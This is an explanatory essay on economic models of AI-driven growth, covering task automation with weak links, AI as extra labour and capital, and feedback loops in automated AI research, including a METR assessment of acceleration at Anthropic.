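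How much growth automation "caused" depends on the definition. If only the moment when a task switches from labor to machines counts, automation caused none of the growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In an early version of their paper, the experiment that now removes 87% of TFP growth after 1950 removed "essentially all" of it.

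The result is also sensitive to σ. The loss is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. At GATE's value of 0.61, the baseline would have to be about −2% a year. People, or the rest of the economy, would have had to become steadily less productive for seven decades, which is hard to believe. A σ of 0.61 therefore suggests that the AI tool has overstated past automation.

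The study's main weakness is that Deep Research may have exaggerated the pace of automation. If the true pace was half what it reported, the baseline could be as high as 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random error, but not a consistent tendency to exaggerate.

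### What the model implies for the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines more than they improve people. Better machines make it profitable to automate more tasks, which raises output and so funds more research. This feedback makes growth accelerate for at least the next 50 years in every version of the model.

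In the first calibration, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

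In newer simulations from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth accelerates a little faster. It reaches 13% in the version modelled on computers, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". According to the blog Bayesian Investor, this happens in 2040.

In the very long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. But in the slow calibration, the paths with and without such tasks are almost identical for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from data over the next few decades which path the economy is on.

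Between these cases lies one in which the share of tasks left to people approaches zero without reaching it. Whether growth explodes then depends on a number Φ, approximately

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one and keeps rising if Φ is above one. For business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use 0.5% for people, 1.7% for automation and 3% for output, and get a Φ close to one. The full model gives 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. For computers, Φ is about 2.

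The slow calibration is therefore close to the threshold of Φ = 1. Setting σ = 0.5 in the approximation gives Φ = 1.3, and growth would then eventually explode even if AI only continued past trends. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades does not depend on Φ being below one, but the claim that growth eventually stabilizes does.

### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

Critics mostly accept Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic but dispute the inputs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the historical accounting sound but sees nothing in the model specific to AI. Its parameters come from decades in which no machine could write software or hold a conversation, and AI may change them. For example, it might help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, which would make research more productive than the historical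 relationship implies.

The historical data end in 2023 for business as a whole and in 2017 for several industries, before AI agents did much paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, a rough guide to the recent pace, the share of freelance projects that still needed a human fell at a rate of 18% a year, over four times the fastest automation rate in the historical data. But the index measures what AI can do in one kind of digital work, not how widely it is used.

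Jones and Tonetti answer the objection partly with their second, fast calibration, which departs from past trends by assuming that every industry progresses as fast as computer manufacturing. They describe the two calibrations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. American growth stayed near 2% a year through the spread of electricity and computers, which is a reason for caution about claims that AI is different. Jones adds the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a well-known race for driverless vehicles in 2005. The fast calibration is simple to check because it predicts growth above 6% by 2030.

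Coey's objection about the direction of research is harder to answer from history. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks in fixed proportions. But a company that removes a weak link holding back a whole industry would make a lot of money, so companies should aim their research at those tasks. If they succeed, the human-only share falls faster than the model predicts.

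One reply is that inventors have always had an incentive to aim at bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first, and the measured 1.7% a year already includes whatever inventors achieved this way. The remaining tasks are the ones inventors have not managed to automate. This reply is strong if AI is one more tool for inventors, but weaker if AI greatly increases how much research companies can direct at a chosen task.

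AI might also make people more productive at tasks it cannot do itself. Jones and Tonetti's model rules this out because it treats people and machines as alternatives within each task. Coey thinks that people and AI working together on a task may better describe how AI is used. This could matter a great deal, because the ceiling on output rises one for one with people's productivity on the remaining tasks. If AI made people 8% faster at these tasks every year, the ceiling would rise by about 8% a year even with no further automation, compared with the 0.5% that the model allows. Merali's trial with office professionals found gains of about that size, but on tasks that the best models could do well by themselves. Nobody has shown similar gains on tasks that AI cannot do.

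Coey's proposal for digital workers adds a third kind of labour to each task, supplied by AI systems whose number grows with investment. The human workforce grows by about 1% a year in the model, while a digital workforce could grow as fast as companies can pay for chips and power. Digital workers can raise or remove the limit on output only by doing tasks that previously only people could do. On tasks that machines already perform, they have the same effect as adding more machines, which leaves the limit unchanged.

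Bayesian Investor expects this, arguing that AI has become general enough to learn almost any task and that robots will match a typical person at general physical labour by about 2030. The remaining weak links would be shortages of things like energy, so the elasticity σ would no longer matter for human labour. Growth would be at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest case.

Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task, so the disagreement is about dates, above all when robots will become good and plentiful enough for physical work. Bayesian Investor infers that date from rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks such as METR's and from recent experiments with dexterous robots. Neither is direct evidence of how quickly factories can build robots, or of how many of the tasks in a hospital or on a building site those robots will be able to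 finish.

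## Models in which AI adds workers and capital

Economists can also count an AI system that does a person's work as an extra worker. Barak used this idea for a rough calculation in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y ∝ K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponent on labour is an elasticity, so 1% more workers raise output by about 0.6%. Capital stays fixed, so extra workers share the same buildings and machines. The American workforce is about 160 million, so adding 10 million AI workers multiplies output by (170/160)^0.6, a rise of about 4%. Adding 50 million raises output by 18%, and doubling the workforce raises it by about 50%.

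To consider how fast the number of AI workers might grow, Barak then assumed that the time horizon quadruples every year. He split this growth equally between the number of AI workers and their quality, meaning the range of tasks they can do. Their number therefore doubles every year. The table applies his formula to a stock that starts at 100,000.

| Year | AI workers, millions | Output above its level without AI | Growth added that year |
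|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 9% | 4% |
| 9 | 51.2 | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 35% | 14% |

AI workers barely affect GDP for the first five years, but they add 14% in the tenth year. If their quality stayed fixed, their number could grow even faster. Barak noted that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling at least tenfold a year, and at that rate 100,000 workers would become 100 million in three years.

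The calculation treats AI workers as interchangeable with people in every job, so it has no weak links. It also leaves out what AI workers cost and who pays for them.

### Labour that output can buy

A growing economy can buy more machines but not more people. Because production needs both machines and workers, adding machines to a fixed workforce raises output by less and less. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), sustained growth has therefore required technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2% a year in rich countries.

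AI could remove this limit by making machines a close enough substitute for workers. Firms would spend output on chips and robots, whose labour would produce more output to spend on chips and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this loop to explain why AI might speed up growth when electricity and computers did not, since no earlier technology let firms build a general substitute for workers.

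The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which output is AK + BL. Here K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. One unit of capital produces A in a year, and one worker produces B. Suppose A is 0.5, the economy invests 40% of its output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, capital and output both grow by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10% a year, without any improvement in technology. If A doubles to 1, the growth rate rises to 30%, and it keeps rising for as long as machines keep getting more productive.

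Capital can drive growth by itself if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, so the loop does not require perfect substitution.

Growth can even keep rising when the economy cannot build some of its inputs, if better technology makes up for them. Let α be the elasticity of output with respect to everything the economy can build, and r the elasticity of technology with respect to research spending. We can then write Trammell and Korinek's condition as

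α + r > 1

To see why, suppose output rises by 1% and the economy spends 1% more on both machines and research. Output then rises by another (α + r)%. If that is more than 1%, each round of reinvestment has a larger effect than the last, and growth accelerates. If it is less than 1%, each round has a smaller effect, and lasting growth requires a growing population.

A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that r is about 0.32 for the American economy. Capital's exponent, α, is about a third today, so the sum is about 0.65, which is below 1, and the condition fails. If machines could do all work, natural resources would be the only input that could not be built. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5%, so α would be about 0.95 and the sum about 1.27, which meets the condition. It would then fail only if resources became so scarce that their share rose above about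 32%.

Growth would jump even if research did not speed up. If technology improves at a constant rate, long-run output growth equals that rate divided by 1 − α, where α is capital's share of income. At the 1.2% TFP growth that Jones and Tonetti report for American business, output would eventually grow 1.8% a year if α is a third and 24% if α is 0.95.

The loop also has to be cheap enough to run. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, which has no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

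cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2024 hardware prices. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country. If the brain performs 10^16 operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the condition cannot realistically hold until chips get cheaper.

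The $15,000 buys only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest about 83% of its output. Explosive growth in this model therefore depends on cheap robots, or on robots that each do the work of several people.

There is no sign yet that the loop has started. Trammell and Korinek cite the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for evidence of it in American data and found that growth was not speeding up and that information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply. Updating his analysis to 2025 did not change these conclusions.

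### Inside the GATE model

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the loop for the whole world. It starts with world output of $110 trillion and calculates the choices of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximizes the value households get from consumption over time. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and software research.

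Buying chips quickly is expensive because new chip factories take about two years to build. Under *GATE*'s default settings, adding 10% to the world's computing power in a year costs about a third more per unit than adding a tiny amount, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. About 30% of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year.

Research makes chips and software more efficient, with diminishing returns and up to a fixed limit. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better chips have to be bought before they help. The planner divides the resulting effective compute between training AI models and running them.

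Training determines which tasks AI can do. Each tenfold increase in training compute raises the share of tasks AI can automate by the same number of percentage points, until AI can do all of them.

The amount of computing used to run AI determines how much labour it supplies. Replacing one worker takes a billion times more computing for the hardest task than for the easiest. By the economic model's default figures, the world could run about 10^28 operations a year at the start of 2025. That would be enough to replace ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if an AI capable of the hardest task existed.

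The model then combines human and AI labour across all tasks, using the weak-link formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Capital enters with an exponent of 0.35 and labour with 0.65. The planner reinvests part of the output, and the next year begins with more chips, better software and more capital.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year once AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They do not believe the default timing, which has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027.

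A more cautious version of the model makes three changes at once. The planner considers only a tenth of the benefit of research, as a company might if its competitors could copy its discoveries. Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With these changes, growth is about 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive only near full automation.

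The uncertainty mainly reduces investment. The default planner immediately spends 24% of world output on AI, or about $25 trillion a year. Undervaluing research hardly changes this figure, but adding the uncertainty about full automation lowers it to about 15%.

AI can raise output less if workers stay in their old tasks. When AI can do 40% of tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise output to 3.7 times its level without automation if workers move freely to other tasks, but only 2.2 times if none move. Both figures allow capital to grow along with output. At 12% annual growth, output would rise 2.2-fold in seven years, and growth could continue at that pace only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

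The investment figures are a serious problem for the model. Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with commitments of $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project, and they cannot fully explain the gap. The growth rates depend on this spending, because an economy that bought fewer chips would have fewer AI workers by the time AI could do 40% of tasks, and would grow by less than 12%.

GATE also assumes that software can replace people in physical work without robots, and it leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology. Both assumptions make growth too fast. But the model also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. In its summary of *GATE*, Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

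### How complex human work is

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on the complexity of human tasks, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In their model, the limit on the complexity of tasks machines can do rises exponentially. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some work always remains for people. If there is a maximum, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as the ability to do every task a human can.

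| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year and never run out | Output and wages grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year; wages collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall quickly, then slowly | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

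Business as usual follows the same arithmetic as the ceiling on output. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so growth is 1%/(1 − 0.5), or 2%. The 18% comes from how quickly capital can reproduce itself:

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) / 2 = (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2

Impatience is the rate at which households discount future consumption, and the 2 reflects their reluctance to consume less now in exchange for more later. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, growth after full automation would be 8%. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to output per unit of capital, which has little to do with AI.

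Capital also limits growth before full automation. In the paper's model, long-run growth is twice the rate at which the human-only share falls, until that rate reaches 9% a year and growth reaches 18%. Automating faster than that does not raise long-run growth, because the economy cannot build machines quickly enough to use the extra automation.

The 9% threshold also makes the distinction between limited and unlimited complexity less important. Barak's slow case, at about 9% a year, would be enough for 18% growth even if people always had some work left. For both growth and wages, the speed of automation matters at least as much as whether it ever finishes. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can fall without full automation if automation proceeds too quickly.

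### Land, energy and chips

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century. They examined nine objections and judged each unlikely to prevent it, though several could be right at once.

Limits on energy and land would eventually end explosive growth, but they would not prevent it from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu write that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to both, it could rise roughly a hundredfold, which would take between 17 and 18 years at 30% a year.

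Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Growth then eventually stops, even in the business-as-usual scenario, because technology stays constant in their version. In Trammell and Korinek's version, technology keeps improving, and growth can still be more than ten times faster than before automation when the resource earns 5% of income.

It is uncertain how quickly anyone could build the power stations. The GATE paper acknowledges that electricity supply and chip-making capacity might slow AI in ways the model does not capture. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate worldwide. They think this is feasible with AI's help, but China was catching up by adopting technology that other countries already had.

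Chips are a tighter constraint. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The world's workforce is about 3.6 billion people. The stock of computing power has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would take about seven years for the number of virtual researchers it could run to match the workforce.

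Keeping up that pace would be expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, which accounts for a sevenfold increase over the seven years. Spending would have to rise fiftyfold to supply the rest. In GATE, current spending on AI computing is $200 billion a year, and fifty times that is about 9% of world output. This is physically possible, but investors would have to expect enormous returns. Software more efficient than the brain would reduce the spending needed.

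### Rules, preferences and time

Governments could restrict the training of AI models or ban AI from courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be large. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but smugglers got around the rules, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s.

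Korinek and Suh's model supports the point about incentives. They simulate a government that limits automation to maximize wage growth. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually they eliminate almost all the output the economy could have produced.

The British precedent applies less well to rules about who may do a job. A ban on exporting machines fails once other countries get the machines. But a country that requires a human judge or doctor can enforce that rule at home whatever other countries do, and the protected tasks become weak links in its economy.

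Customers may also insist on human service. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people valued a quarter of all tasks only when a human did them, and the elasticity of substitution were a third, output could still rise eightfold. They think 5% to 10% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7 are more realistic, which would allow output to rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

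With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 and 10% of tasks reserved for people, output would rise 27-fold. That would mean growth of 39% a year if the rise took ten years, but 18% if it took twenty. Whether the reserved tasks prevent explosive growth therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the other tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the most compelling objections to explosive growth. Some tasks, especially physical ones, may need vastly more computing or data than others. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year, well short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. They reply that even the largest plausible gap in computing needs would delay full automation by at most 30 to 40 years. A 10,000-fold rise over 35 years would average 30% a year, just meeting the threshold, while a 27-fold rise over the same period would average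 only 10%.

Average growth rates also don't show when the growth would come. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last few adds far more output than automating the first few. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, firms automate the same number of tasks every year, but growth is slow at first and extremely fast near full automation.

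## Models in which AI speeds up research

AI workers can also do research, which may raise growth more than the goods and services they produce. An extra factory worker adds one worker's output, but a better chip design raises output wherever firms use it. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If better models speed up this research enough, AI progress could accelerate without more chips or human researchers. This depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

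### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Growth economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI researchers have adapted it. In its original form, the equation is

yearly gain in technology = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first.

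Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, every advance lowers the growth rate. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising:

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. The 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues implies a value of about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, TFP growth of 1.2% a year requires research effort to grow by about 3.75% a year, doubling every 19 years. A country cannot sustain that growth in research effort indefinitely with people alone unless its population also keeps growing.

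AI researchers could remove this limit. If AI does all the research on AI software, the amount of research labour is the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L changes the growth rate to δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that the returns to research are above one, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, even with a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency then becomes infinite after a finite time:

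time to infinity = 1 / ((λ − β) × starting growth rate)

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 years. If β is 0.3, this takes just over five years. But if β is 0.75, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last.

Ord shows that software can become infinitely efficient by some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if the time needed to develop each new generation of AI shrinks towards zero. If designing and training a new model always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Nobody expects software to become infinitely efficient, so a model that predicts a singularity must stop being accurate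 before the predicted date.

### Software, chips and output reinforce each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to an economy with several research sectors. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can improve both software and chips. AI workers also raise output, which pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

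A simplified version of the model, constructed here for illustration, shows how the loops add up. Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in every sector, and suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f%. This improves software and chips by f% times the returns to research in each field. Output rises by about 1.5f%, partly through production and partly through other research, and pays for that many more chips. All three effects increase AI labour again, so growth explodes if

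f × (returns in software + returns in chips + 1.5) > 1

If the returns are 1 for software and 5 for chips, roughly what Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's Law imply, the threshold is 1/7.5, or about 13% of tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports the same figure from the full model for an economy where AI does the same share of tasks in every sector. If AI does 8% of tasks, the long-run growth rate doubles.

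Chip research has such a large effect because its returns have diminished slowly. In the full model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. The ratio is only five in the simplified version, which illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce the full model exactly.

The paper's best-known simulation, which assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1, chips add 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and output adds about 0.08, for a total of 1.33. Software alone would just reach the threshold of 1, and the small amount of automation elsewhere takes the economy past it. If the returns to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not explode.

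The six years also depend on how fast AI software is already improving. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance has fallen by two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has tripled each year. They warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity.

Another driver is the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means there are no weak links. Adding AI labour on 5% of tasks can then raise output without limit, though very slowly. If labour's share of income is two-thirds and capital is fixed, a thousand times as much AI labour on those tasks raises output by 26%, and a million times as much raises it by 58%. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output could rise by at most about 8%, however much AI labour there was.

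AI software could therefore improve enormously while GDP hardly changed, unless AI also took over more tasks in the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite weak links if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The simulation with a fixed 5% does not test this, so its six-year result is not a GDP forecast.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop inside AI research, without the rest of the economy. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in compute or human researchers, if three numbers multiply to more than one:

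returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms

They use 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points, so the third number is 0.065/0.01, or 6.5. The loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency produces 1% more research effort, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

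Their estimate of the actual effect is about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI for engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about twelvefold.

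A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. At 9% per point, its strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6%, then another 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4% including the first 1%. If human researchers and compute kept growing at their usual rates, this feedback could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress without becoming self-sustaining.

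The 9% is probably too high as an average, partly because it covers only one part of research. But the recent effect could be larger than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent effect would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests that inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The gap between the estimated 9% and the 15% threshold is therefore only weak evidence that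 AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration.

Fixed compute could also stop the loop. Many algorithmic improvements work well only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If that is typical, AI researchers would soon need more chips to benefit from better algorithms. But developers may have found so many scale-dependent improvements because they expected to keep scaling up, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

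### Fast progress that does not reach the economy

The loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe depends only on the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms, not the broad ones that most other work requires. A model might become excellent at making training code run faster, a task where a computer can check the results, without getting better at running a care home.

Faster algorithmic progress raises GDP growth only if it also makes broad capabilities improve faster. Suppose growth in algorithmic efficiency doubles from 110 to 220 log points a year, but each 1% gain in efficiency now raises broad capabilities by only half as much. Broad capabilities then improve no faster than before, so there is no reason to expect GDP growth to rise. This could happen if further progress on most jobs depended on training data that nobody had collected.

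The acceleration in algorithmic progress might also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, total efficiency at most doubles. Other improvements also have limits. For example, software that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as fast.

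Narrow progress in AI could also spill over into broad capabilities. AI that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with jobs that provide little training data. Broad capabilities could then improve quite suddenly, and the jump would be hard to predict from their past growth.

Revenue and investment can sustain the loop before AI visibly affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company can buy more chips with its own revenue, which has grown about threefold a year across the industry, and that labs raise most of their budgets from investors. Spending on AI would eventually have to stop growing faster than the economy, and political opposition could slow it sooner. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

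### Why efficiency is the likely limit

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. The other models partly combine the two. Tadepalli's terms differ from everyday usage, because an AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient rather than more capable.

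As in the production of goods, neither kind of progress is enough without the other. An acceleration that sustains itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers therefore requires both of these conditions:

efficiency growth / growth of research effort > 1

growth of the ceiling on research output / growth of research effort > 1

The ceiling (research output with unlimited AI labour) rises as the human-only share falls. The smaller ratio determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

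Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown by about 86 log points a year. Efficiency has risen by about 92 log points a year, or 1.07 times the growth in staff. Software progress alone has raised the ceiling by about 297 log points a year, or 3.45 times the growth in staff. Both central estimates meet the conditions, but the one for efficiency does so by only 7%.

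Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The main estimate is 117 log points a year, based on the prices of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for better hardware. Three others, based on training compute, are 99, 92 and 9 log points a year. With the estimate of 9, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1.

Tadepalli combined these uncertainties by drawing 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

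The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on the assumption that the model is right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress. It is close to half mainly because the central efficiency ratio is close to one, so a wide range of inputs puts many draws on each side of the threshold. The data come from years when people did most AI research, and the measurements cover different periods.

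The ranking of the two conditions is less certain than the 80% implies. At the baseline elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the capability condition holds only if k, the exponent that links time horizons to hours of work, is above about 0.38. The METR tasks give higher values, but GDPval's broader set of jobs gives about 0.34, which is too low. If the elasticity is 0.3, k has to exceed 0.68, but the METR estimates go as low as 0.52, so capability could be the limit.

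The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress however many AI researchers there are. It does not cover fully automated research. It treats AI that is much better than people at judging which ideas to pursue as only an efficiency gain, although some forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion.

| Model | What has to exceed the threshold | Threshold | Estimate |
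|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, without weak links | Share of tasks AI does in every sector | 13% | Not estimated |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Extra research effort per index point | 15% | 9% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Efficiency growth relative to research effort | 1 | 1.07 |
| Tadepalli, capability | Growth of the ceiling relative to research effort | 1 | 3.45 |

The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli can both be right. The 9% describes the help that better models have given research so far, when people still did much of the work. Tadepalli's ratios describe what happens after AI has taken over most research tasks, if past rates of improvement relative to research effort continue. The feedback could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

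### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether AI research has already accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

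The assessment's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Yearly gains on it rose from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 points afterwards, according to a chart from the assessment reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates that yearly gains rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give factors between 1.1 and 2.9.

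Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores on its own index may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison could understate its progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Readers cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from better data, new methods or additional staff because of Anthropic's redactions.

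The pace of progress can double even if the acceleration cannot sustain itself. The feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is too weak to sustain itself, yet it could eventually raise the pace of algorithmic progress 2.4-fold. A growth rate that kept rising while staff and compute stayed constant would be stronger evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, but no leading company has held them constant. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

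The assessment covers mainly well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about broad capabilities. At the illustrative overall elasticity of 0.005 from the time horizon to GDP, doubling the horizon's growth from 193 to 386 log points a year would add about one percentage point to GDP growth. If the acceleration is mostly in narrow capabilities, the addition could be close to zero.

### Forecasts of an AI researcher and the timing of GDP effects

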